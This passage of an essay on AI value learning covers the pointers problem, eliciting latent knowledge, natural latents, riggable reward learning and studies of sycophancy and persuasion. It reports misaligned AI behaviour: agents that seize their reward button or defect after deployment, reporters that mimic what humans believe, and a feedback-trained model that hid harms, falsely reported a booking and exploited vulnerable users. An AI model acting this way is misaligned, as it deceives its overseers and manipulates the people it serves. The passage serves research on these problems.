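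Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what somebody wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country she rarely hears about. She ranks one of these worlds low if the pictures include a news report of mass graves. Otherwise she notices nothing and ranks it with the peaceful ones. The AI concludes that she objects to news reports of mass graves. It would prefer a censor who stopped 95% of the reports to a peacekeeping force that stopped half of the killing.

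The AI has learned the principal's estimate of how good each world is, but she cares about how good it actually is. Wentworth considers asking her to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the world. This would work if she could predict everything that followed from each action, but she cannot, and some actions may not fit into her model at all. For example, a premodern thinker asked to approve a plan for genetic engineering would not have understood it.

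If the AI uses the principal's model of the world, it predicts badly, but the things she values may not be defined in the AI's own model. The pointers problem is to find which variables, if any, in the world or in another model of it correspond to the latent variables in her model.

In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that an advanced AI would understand English, so she could pick out the right variables by describing them. Wentworth replied that the AI must also be trained to act on them. Ngo thought this was a separate problem, which is the gap between understanding and motive that Soares described. But even if a successor is perfectly motivated and understands every word the smoker says about her phlegm, it still has to decide what in her body, if anything, she is talking about.

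### When the valued thing does not exist

Wentworth also asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The question is harder than it first looks, even though nobody needs to make ghosts happy if there are none. Demski shows the difficulty by changing the example in a follow-up with the same title. A woman tries to please the ghosts of her ancestors, as does almost everyone she knows. The ghosts are her reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering her relatives, but then she learns that they don't exist.

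Demski describes three ways she might react:

- She might drop the explanations and keep the values, so that she still thinks lying is wrong.
- She might drop every value that she used to explain by ghosts. She would still enjoy beauty and dancing, but no longer care much about truth or family.
- She might sort through her values, keeping those she would have come to hold anyway and dropping those that the belief in ghosts had distorted.

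If she knows how she would react, and trusts that reaction, the successor only has to infer it. Demski thinks the difficulty arises when she doesn't trust it. The successor might correctly predict that she would react to the news by abandoning her family, but she would not want it to conclude that this reveals her true values. She would want to think it over first, which raises all the difficulties of defining values by reflection.

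One could object that few people are like this. Most of the woman's motives probably never depended on ghosts, and she would go on protecting her children because she loves them. Even the incense she lights for her grandmother may have other causes, such as the smell or the opinion of the neighbours. A total collapse is therefore unlikely, but the successor has a lot to find out. It should buy her more incense if she lights it for the smell, but perhaps tell her the truth if she lights it only for her grandmother. Seeing her light it every evening doesn't show which reason she has.

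Many other things people value fall in between. Demski's example is depression, which people describe as a single hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other, as when poor sleep lowers someone's mood and low mood disturbs her sleep. With five symptoms, a model that links every pair directly needs ten links, while one with a hidden cause needs only five. The hidden cause is a convenient simplification, but people who use it come to care about the cause itself and want to get rid of it.

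Suppose an AI has only the detailed model, which contains nothing called depression. It could treat the symptoms more effectively than people can, but its instructions are to reduce something that isn't in its model. Demski warns that the AI might try to convince people that depression has been cured, or might adopt their cruder model and give worse treatment.

### Translating values or deferring to a better judge

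Wentworth thinks of the two models as languages and wants the most faithful translation between them. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognize this instead of using the least bad one. Demski also objects that the principal may have no reason to want a translation. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she does not, she will distrust its plans for the moon, however well it has translated her goals.

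Demski prefers to start from what the principal would accept. She cannot follow the detailed model of depression, but she can believe that somebody else judges her depression better than she does. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. The principal might well trust this psychiatrist's judgment of her depression over her own. Likewise, she can ask that the AI's estimates track the true level of depression, as she understands truth. She should not ask that they match her own estimates, because the AI could achieve that by fooling her.

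This has the advantage of leaving the decision with the principal, but she may be a poor judge of experts. The smoker who believes in humours would probably have most confidence in a learned physician who bled her. Demski argues that the AI should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, and should learn from them how they want it to handle a change of ontology, though how well this works depends on how well they reflect.

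Wentworth said that the argument moved him towards deference, but he still expects a general method of translation to exist. It would report an error when a concept, such as ghosts, had no counterpart. For most purposes this seems the more useful proposal, because the designer can see from an error exactly where the principal needs to be consulted. This works only if the method never accepts a bad match. De Blanc's method always produces a map, so it never gives such a warning.

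### Questions about a hidden diamond

In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center turned part of the problem into a concrete task called eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, a machine guards a diamond in a vault. The machine's predictor forecasts what the cameras will show if the machine carries out a given plan. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the cameras. The predictor then forecasts an image of the diamond, even though its internal state may well reflect the theft.

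The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". They train it on cases where people know the answer. Two quite different reporters would do well:

- A direct translator works out what the predictor's state implies about the diamond and says so.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and says that.

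The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. Mistakes in the training data favor the human simulator. If people were fooled in 50 of 10,000 cases, the human simulator would match all 10,000 of their answers and the direct translator only 9,950. This is Demski's distinction between estimates that track the truth and estimates that agree with the principal's.

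Preferring the simpler reporter might not help either. According to a comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a strong demand for simplicity could rule out the direct translator, because it may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor. A human simulator needs a model of people, which does not get longer as the predictor improves.

The essay questions whether a complete solution is possible. If a method could reliably extend people's answers from easy questions to some harder ones, one could add the new answers to the training data and run it again. A finite set of answers might then settle every question, including questions about values, and it is hard to see where all that information would come from. One reader replied that a reporter might answer the easy questions and a few of the hard ones, which would be enough for guarding a diamond,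 even if the process could not be repeated forever.

### Whether ontology is a separate problem

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, discussed with Christiano whether anyone should work on ontology separately from the principal's mistakes. She had compared two designs for a machine that learns values from behaviour. The first assumes that the principal's values concern things in the machine's ontology, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does. In the second, the machine infers the principal's ontology, works out the principal's values in those terms, and translates them into its own with a map like de Blanc's.

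Under the first design, the machine may wrongly conclude that the smoker likes coughing, because she smokes whenever she coughs and, in the machine's picture of the world, smoking makes coughs worse. To avoid this error, its model of her mistakes would have to include her belief in humours, so it would still have to represent her ontology. The second design avoids the error, but Taylor thought it would need an extremely powerful and reliable map and was pessimistic about finding one.

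Christiano saw little point in solving this part first. He expected any method for separating goals from mistakes to deal with ontology along the way, and he did not expect solving ontology to help with that separation. He also doubted that human knowledge consists of coarse summaries of physical facts. A person's knowledge of her dog depends on physics in principle, but she does not represent it that way. Taylor mostly agreed, but she thought easier versions could still be useful, for instance in a machine with a concrete physical task such as making diamonds, and she saw no promising way to solve the harder problem directly.

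Christiano seems right about the smoker's cigarettes, since a good account of why she smokes will mention humours. But a complete account of the behaviour of the woman with the ghosts, including the false belief that leads her to light incense, still leaves the successor to choose among three ways of continuing her values without that belief.

### Concepts that every good model contains

If all good models of the world shared certain concepts, a principal could state her values in terms of those concepts and expect any successor to understand them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which an agent can be sure of this. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and their models make exactly the same predictions about both. Alice explains the connection between the two parts with latent variables $\Lambda^A$,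 and Bob explains it with latent variables $\Lambda^B$. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent variables determine hers, whichever ones he uses.

Her variable must meet two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the variable is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The other is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out the variable. In terms of entropy,

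$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. It can be estimated from any fair-sized portion of the gas, and distant portions are independent of each other once the temperature is known. De Blanc's agent, which had to keep a region at a certain temperature, may therefore have little difficulty carrying its goal over to a new physics.

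The theorem is that Alice has her guarantee if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is a natural latent. If it is a natural latent, Alice's variable can be read from either part, so it is information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Bob's variables also make the two parts independent, so they must contain all the shared information and therefore determine Alice's variable. Conversely, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, or $X_2$. Alice's variable must follow from his in both cases, so it follows from each part alone, which is redundancy.

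The result also holds approximately. If Bob's mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and Alice's redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, then

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly because the flips are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant because both batches usually give the same one. Before any flips, Carol has 1 bit of uncertainty about the first median. After seeing only the second batch, she has 0.058 bits on average, almost all from coins so close to fair that the median could be either heads or tails. The theorem implies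 that anyone who knows the bias has, on average, at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median.

The example illustrates the inequality, but the median is not a natural latent. If the first batch has 990 heads, the second will probably have about 990 too, and knowing only that heads came up more often would not explain the similarity.

### How far the guarantee reaches

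The smoker's phlegm could pass this test even though the theory of humours is false. Suppose she believes that her phlegm is high on half of all days, and that her morning and evening coughs each show whether it is high. If the successor predicts the coughs exactly as she does, its own account of her airways must determine whether what she calls phlegm is high. The successor could then reduce her phlegm without believing in humours.

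But a successor is supposed to predict better than its principal. Suppose it knows that the two coughs disagree on one day in ten. If "phlegm" means whatever the morning cough shows, the evening cough now leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. The general bound rises to 0.94 bits for a concept that contains only 1 bit, so it guarantees almost nothing. In this case one can prove a tighter bound of 0.47 bits, which corresponds to misjudging her phlegm on one day in ten. The translation is about as bad as her prediction, which is tolerable. But the theorem doesn't determine whether she would rather have a good morning or a good evening on the days when they differ.

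Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only on the chosen observables, so the successor may know far more than the smoker about everything else, including what tobacco will do to her in thirty years. This is a substantial defence, and it fits the history of science, where general relativity reproduces Newton's predictions for ordinary speeds and weak gravity. The defence is weakest for values about things the principal predicts badly.

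Many things people value also fail the redundancy condition. Few parts of the world reveal a hidden atrocity. The name on the spacecraft and the happiness of the missing friend leave no trace in anything the person will see again, so the theorem does not cover most of the examples used to illustrate the pointers problem. Depression, as Demski describes it, fails both conditions. Poor sleep alone does not show that someone is depressed, and it affects her mood directly, so the symptoms remain connected even when the level of depression is known. Grouping the symptoms would help with redundancy, since half of a long questionnaire may identify most depressed people, but it would not remove the direct effects of one symptom on another.

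A concept that fails the conditions may still translate, because the theorem shows only that translation isn't guaranteed for every possible successor. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn words from a handful of examples, and that researchers have found many recognizable human concepts inside neural networks. This suggests that models often converge on the same concepts in practice. Their paper is mathematical, though, and does not test whether these shared concepts are natural latents, or whether they are the ones people value.

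In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers the possibility that human concepts have no faithful translation into a machine's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the machine. Fully aligning its values with people's would then be impossible. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in such a machine, but expected much larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand" and human values. Wentworth later answered that a machine might still need such concepts to predict people, even if it never applied them to itself. A designer could then use those concepts to specify the machine's goals, at least for values that affect what people say and do.

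Even a perfect translation can lose what the principal cared about. Suppose the woman who lights incense hears knocking upstairs and in the hall on the same nights, and concludes that her grandmother's ghost is restless. The cause is a loose shutter. Either noise reveals whether the shutter is loose, and the noises are otherwise independent, so "the ghost is restless" is a natural latent. The successor can translate it as "the shutter is loose", so that fixing the shutter counts as calming the ghost. But the woman wanted her grandmother to be happy, and she might not accept a fixed shutter as a substitute. To find out, the successor would have to tell her about the shutter, which could change what she wants.

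## Learning the principal's values without changing them

A successor can hardly avoid changing its principal a little, since even a question can give her an idea. The woman who lights incense for her grandmother, for example, may want something different once the successor tells her about the loose shutter. This becomes dangerous when the successor scores better, by its own measure, if she changes in one direction rather than another. It then has a reason to push her that way, even if its designer gave it no goal except serving her.

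### Taking over the reward signal

*Robust Delegation*, the MIRI essay by Demski and Garrabrant, considers an agent that gets a reward whenever people press a button to show they like what it did. A sufficiently intelligent agent will try to take control of the button, which is known as wireheading. It may behave well during training and seize the button only after deployment. Hiding the button in a box doesn't help, even if the box can work out what reward people would want to give and punishes any tampering, because the agent wants high output from the box and so still has a reason to break in.

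The incentive disappears if the designer changes how the agent scores its plans. Suppose the smoker presses a button when she is pleased. If the successor helps her quit, she will press it perhaps 50 times this year. If it tapes the button down, it will record a million presses. An agent that scores plans by predicted presses will therefore choose to tape the button down. If it instead scores the predicted outcome by its current estimate of what she values, taping the button adds nothing to the plan's score, because a jammed button does not make her healthier. Dewey's value learner scores plans in this second way, weighting possible utility functions by their probability.

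But a value learner cannot use today's estimate forever, since the point of learning is to improve it. So it scores each possible future using what it would know about her values by then. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. In a future where the smoker has taken it, all the evidence shows that she wants more, and the successor can easily supply it. If the successor can score 10 by satisfying her ordinary wishes and 100 by satisfying the craving, it has a reason to give her the drug. Freezing today's estimate would remove that reason, but it would also prevent the successor from ever correcting its errors about her.

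Leading questions are a milder case. They may leave her values as they were and change only the evidence about them.

### Two questions

Suppose the successor has narrowed the principal's values to two candidates, A and B. If she values A, it can achieve an outcome worth 10 to her, and if she values B, only 4. Pursuing the wrong one is worth nothing to her. Before acting, it can ask one of two questions. She answers "A" 90% of the time when asked question 1 and 20% of the time when asked question 2.

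A learner that takes answers at face value will pursue whichever value she names. Before asking, it expects

$$0.9\times 10+0.1\times 4=9.4 \quad\text{from question 1,}\qquad 0.2\times 10+0.8\times 4=5.2 \quad\text{from question 2.}$$

It therefore asks question 1, because that question usually draws the answer that is easier to satisfy.

Another learner assumes that the principal has one fixed value, either A or B, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. It knows how a principal with each value would answer, and uses Bayes' rule to update those probabilities from her answers.

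| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she says "A" if she values A | 95% | 40% |
| Chance she says "A" if she values B | 85% | 0% |
| Overall chance she says "A" | 90% | 20% |
| Belief that she values A, after "A" | 52.8% | 100% |
| Belief that she values A, after "B" | 25% | 37.5% |
| Average belief after the question | 50% | 50% |

The average for question 1 is 0.9 × 0.528 + 0.1 × 0.25, and for question 2 it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375. Both are one half, so this learner cannot make A more likely, on average, by choosing which question to ask.

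This learner gains from asking only if the answer might change what it does. It should pursue A whenever A's probability is above 4/14, or about 29%. If it asks nothing, it pursues A and expects 5. If it asks question 1, the answer "B" lowers A's probability to 25% and the learner switches to B. The chance of that switch raises its expectation before asking to 5.05. If it asks question 2, it pursues A whatever the principal answers, so its expectation stays at 5. It therefore also asks question 1, but expects to gain only 0.05. If it could satisfy either value to 10, it would prefer question 2, which would raise its expectation from 5 to 7, compared with 5.5 for question 1.

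In this example both learners ask question 1 and act on the answer in the same way, so the principal gets 5.05 on average from either. The face-value learner wrongly expects 9.4, but the error does no harm here. It would do harm if question 1 required a tedious interview that reduced the principal's total by 1. The face-value learner would still prefer to ask it, by 8.4 to 5.2, and would leave her with 4.05 on average. The other learner would skip the interview, pursue A and expect to give her 5.

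The second learner is safe only while its answer rates are right. Suppose its designer assumed that a principal who values B would answer "A" to question 1 just 5% of the time, when the true figure is 85%. A capable successor will learn from experience that the principal answers "A" 90% of the time. If it uses this forecast but still interprets her answers with the designer's rates, it expects its belief in A to rise from 50% to 86% on average and its score to be 8.9, so it again has an incentive to ask the leading question. This could easily happen in practice, because a successor's predictions improve with experience while the designer's assumptions about what her answers mean may not change.

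### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the difference between these learners in general. An agent takes a series of actions and makes an observation after each. A learning process assigns a probability to every reward function $R$, given the complete history $h$ of actions and observations. Let $e(h)$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$ onwards,

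$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent might follow. Otherwise it is riggable. The face-value learner is riggable because question 1 gives an average of $0.9R_A+0.1R_B$ and question 2 gives $0.2R_A+0.8R_B$. For the learner that treats answers as evidence, the average is half of each whichever question it asks.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not alter:

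$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as the goal. Banking is worth 10 to someone with the banker's goal, and medicine is worth 1 to someone with the doctor's. What kind of process this is depends on what the child believes about the parents:

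- If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask settles the career, though the child cannot tell in advance which way.
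- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards, and so the same best behaviour. The counterpart can be very strange, which makes the result less reassuring. In one counterpart for the child with independent parents, whenever both parents would say "banker", the correct goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent would have advised.

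An unriggable process can even reverse what the agent was supposed to learn. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is supposed to get a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The goal is a win for White with probability one half whether or not the agent swaps the rewards, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and plays to lose.

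A worse fault of riggable processes is that they can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it might be learning. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career turns out to be right. A child who knows what both parents will say still asks her, because 10 – 1 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse under both the banker's goal and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its reward functions, in a way that preserves averages, so that the best policy makes such a sacrifice. So if a riggable process looks harmless, that may be only because of the particular goals it is learning.

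They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing money, a stethoscope and the two parents, and treated the mother's answer as the correct one. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1.

| What the agent knew | What it did | What it expected | What it earned by the correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker" | Walked to her to hear it, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 (going straight there earns 9.9) |
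| Both parents would say "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | –0.1 (the stethoscope earns 0.9) |
| Either parent might say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 on average |

The agent in the second row avoided learning which goal was right. As long as it asked nobody, it gave each goal half weight, and half of the banker's reward of 10 was more than it could get as a doctor. Similarly, a successor might avoid the subject of quitting if it expects the smoker to ask for help with it, because that help is difficult to give.

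Armstrong and colleagues illustrate a general remedy with the example of an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximize the reward function that somebody will put in the envelope in an hour, the agent can tamper by writing its own. If they instead tell it to maximize the reward function that somebody would have put there had the agent never been turned on, it gains nothing by tampering, because its own note is no evidence of what that person would have written. Agents built on this principle avoided all three faults on the grid.

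The remedy has two drawbacks. A learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, so designers must decide a great deal in advance. The successor must also pursue what the principal would have said without it, which excludes anything she comes to want because of what it taught her.

### When there is no fixed fact

An uninfluenceable learner treats the principal's values as something that its actions reveal but do not change. The drug does not fit this picture, because the smoker who has taken it really does want more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore drop the assumption. In their model, a person has a cognitive state $\theta$ that includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$.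 The AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the rest of the world. (This differs from the principal who ranked her Saturdays three ways in one day, since nobody had influenced her.)

In their main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob currently scores this at –100, but as a believer he would score each further exposure at +100. No single policy is best by both his current scores and his scores as a believer. If the system adds up his reward as he feels it at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 on the first step, recovers it on the second, and comes out ahead from the third.

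Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible reward functions and a permanent change between them. If her average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, a system that adds up her rewards as she feels them will favour the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Suppose the smoker would get a reward of 1 a day from having quit, but 2 a day from smoking if she no longer minded it, and that the quarrels involved in talking her out of minding would reduce her total reward by 20. A successor that plans for more than 20 days gets a higher total by talking her out of minding.

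Planning less far ahead does not solve the problem. A system that plans only as far as the next click will offer clickbait, even though its users soon lose trust in it. A system that plans further ahead can predict that loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing values a system should serve.

| Objective | Values by which it judges each moment | Main weakness |
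|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | It can lock those values in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had by then without the system | It gives up on improving her values beyond that, and can still favour unwanted influence |
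| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that moment, if they develop just as they would without the system | It often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | It still favours quick influence such as clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody must choose the set, and pursuing it can still change her |
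| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | It often allows nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues show that using initial reward doesn't remove the incentive to change the principal's values, even though the system gains nothing from her future approval. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his initial values encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, although he then loses 10 at every step by his new standards. The system changes his values only as a side effect of giving him what he had wanted.

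ParetoUD, their own proposal, is the most cautious. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the total reward that state $\theta$ would expect and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that no other improves on for some states without being worse for others. The system may still influence her, but only if every version of her would be at least as well off as if it had done nothing.

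This is close to Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, with states of mind in place of frames. Both are fragile because each added frame or state is one more that a policy must satisfy. The set contains every state that the system could bring about, so a more persuasive successor must satisfy more versions of its principal. Natural Bob and believing Bob already disagree enough to rule out everything except inaction. Inaction is also hard to define for a successor that its principal has relied on for years.

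Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple solution, and that designers must either accept a very cautious system or judge for themselves which influence is acceptable. ParetoUD still seems useful as a check. If a plan fails it, some version of the principal would object, and the designer can identify which one before deciding whether the objection matters.

### Systems that learn to please

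Carroll and colleagues note that training recommendation systems on clicks resembles optimizing the real-time objective. The usual way of training language models resembles optimizing the final objective, since people judge an answer after it has affected them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, which initially behaved well, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave higher ratings later in the conversation if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the harms. It also learned to claim that a flight had been booked when the booking tool had failed.

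In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to exploit vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of users, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Mixing in safety data did little to stop this, even when three quarters of the training examples were safety data. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began to suggest that the user might not want to travel. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. The users were other language models following instructions, and Williams and colleagues call the smoking set-up unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what this kind of feedback can teach a model, but not how often it does so in real products.

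Real users seem to reward some influence that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated ratings to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. Training a model on that approval would push it in the direction that Williams and colleagues warned about.

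The evidence from experiments on flattery is more mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who consulted a flattering AI about a conflict were less willing to repair it than people who consulted one that did not flatter. The difference was 28% when the conversation was hypothetical and 10% when it was live. This does not show whether they were less willing than they would have been without AI.

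Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a system that affirmed their views ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became more inclined to take such questions to the AI, relative to friends and family, though they did not spend less time with other people. These effects are small, but they may make it less likely that someone else will correct the system's influence. When 500 other people tried three styles of system, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the affirming one.

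Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that flattering advice can pull people away from their initial leanings. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used the chatbot than if they had no chat. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. A chatbot instructed to flatter more weakened this convergence but did not push people further apart than no chat, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable.

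Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the information in the advice outweighed the flattery, and people became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. This is good evidence against the idea that a flattering system only reinforces what its user already thinks. But a successor can also change someone's values by pulling her towards the middle. Two people who disagree about how much to give to a stranger may each have the right answer for themselves. No one could measure the quality of those decisions directly, though people felt more confident in them after the chat.

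### How far a system can move people

None of these systems was trying to persuade anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are when they do try. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI systems shifted opinions by 5.9 points more than professional charity canvassers did, and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

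The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Most of the effect faded. The AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable four and a half months after the donation study. This is somewhat reassuring about a single conversation, but a successor may talk to its principal every day, and the study does not measure the effects of repeated persuasion.

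Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people could barely tell when a speaker was giving them false information. False claims changed opinions about as much as true ones, and made people feel they had learned just as much. So the greater confidence that Conlon and Schwardmann observed is weak evidence that advice has improved a decision about values.

### Teaching and manipulation

A successor that never influenced its principal would be of little use to the smoker who believes in humours, because she needs to learn what tobacco does. She may want different things once she has learned it. The designer has to allow this kind of influence while still ruling out the drug.

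The structure of the problem does not show whether an influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in the Bob example, while keeping all the numbers, can make the influence seem desirable. For instance, a child might hate his first violin lesson as much as Bob now hates conspiracy theories, and later love playing as much as Bob loves the theories once he believes them. Many people would approve of the lessons. To treat the two cases differently, a designer must add a judgement about which influence is legitimate, much as someone must add one about what counts as a mistake.

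One candidate is truth, since a teacher should leave the pupil with more accurate beliefs. This rules out lying to the smoker about her lungs. But a successor can also mislead her by choosing which truths to mention, as the model did when it left out the harms of smoking. Sharma and colleagues add two conditions, that a person's value judgements should be authentic and that her actions should match her values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly convince her that the land is scrub, pressure her into thinking that economic needs come first, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. They consider some changes harmless, such as losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

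A value learner most needs the condition about authentic judgements, but that condition is also the hardest to apply, because judging whether it is met requires already knowing something about the person's values. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages written by the AI and said things like "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation. Most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them, so regret appears mainly in cases where the influence did not last.

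Requiring the principal's approval in advance would stop the drug, but it might also stop the violin lessons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that serves the values its user has at the start, so it encourages any unhealthy patterns of thought he endorses then. Requiring approval only afterwards would allow the drug. Approval both before and after is stronger evidence than either alone, although a skilled persuader might obtain both.

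A reviewer can also examine how the successor chooses what to say by comparing its present belief about her values with the average belief it expects to hold after the conversation. If it is 50% sure that she values A and expects to be 86% sure on average afterwards, it is relying on the question to produce the answer. This comparison is better than testing whether the successor would still ask question 1 if the payoffs were reversed, so that B was worth 10 and A only 4. Both the face-value learner and the learner that treats answers as evidence would switch to question 2, the latter because only question 2 could then change its decision.

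When the woman's values may change, this comparison has no fixed fact to use. A designer could still forbid the successor from choosing its words based on how easy she will be to satisfy afterwards. The successor could tell her about the shutter because she asked what was knocking, but not because she would need less incense once she stopped believing in ghosts. This rule would not prevent accidental influence, and it works only if the designer can check which forecasts the successor uses.

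The designer can also limit how much the successor says at once. Slowing the AI to a human pace removed its advantage over the practised debaters. It also led people to give lower ratings, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, for how much they had learned, so a limit that protects the smoker from persuasion may also slow her learning about tobacco.

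## Acting while the values are still uncertain

A successor has to act long before it knows what its principal wants. If the smoker runs out of cigarettes, the successor must buy more, refuse, or ask her. It can choose the action that looks best on average across the plausible accounts of her values, leave the decision to her, act only where all those accounts agree, or pursue its best estimate of her values less aggressively.

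Suppose the successor is considering throwing out all the cigarettes in the house while she is at work. It gives a probability of 0.8 that this would be worth +10 to her and 0.2 that it would be worth –20. The plan's expected value is 0.8 × 10 – 0.2 × 20 = 4, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so a successor that maximizes expected value throws them out.

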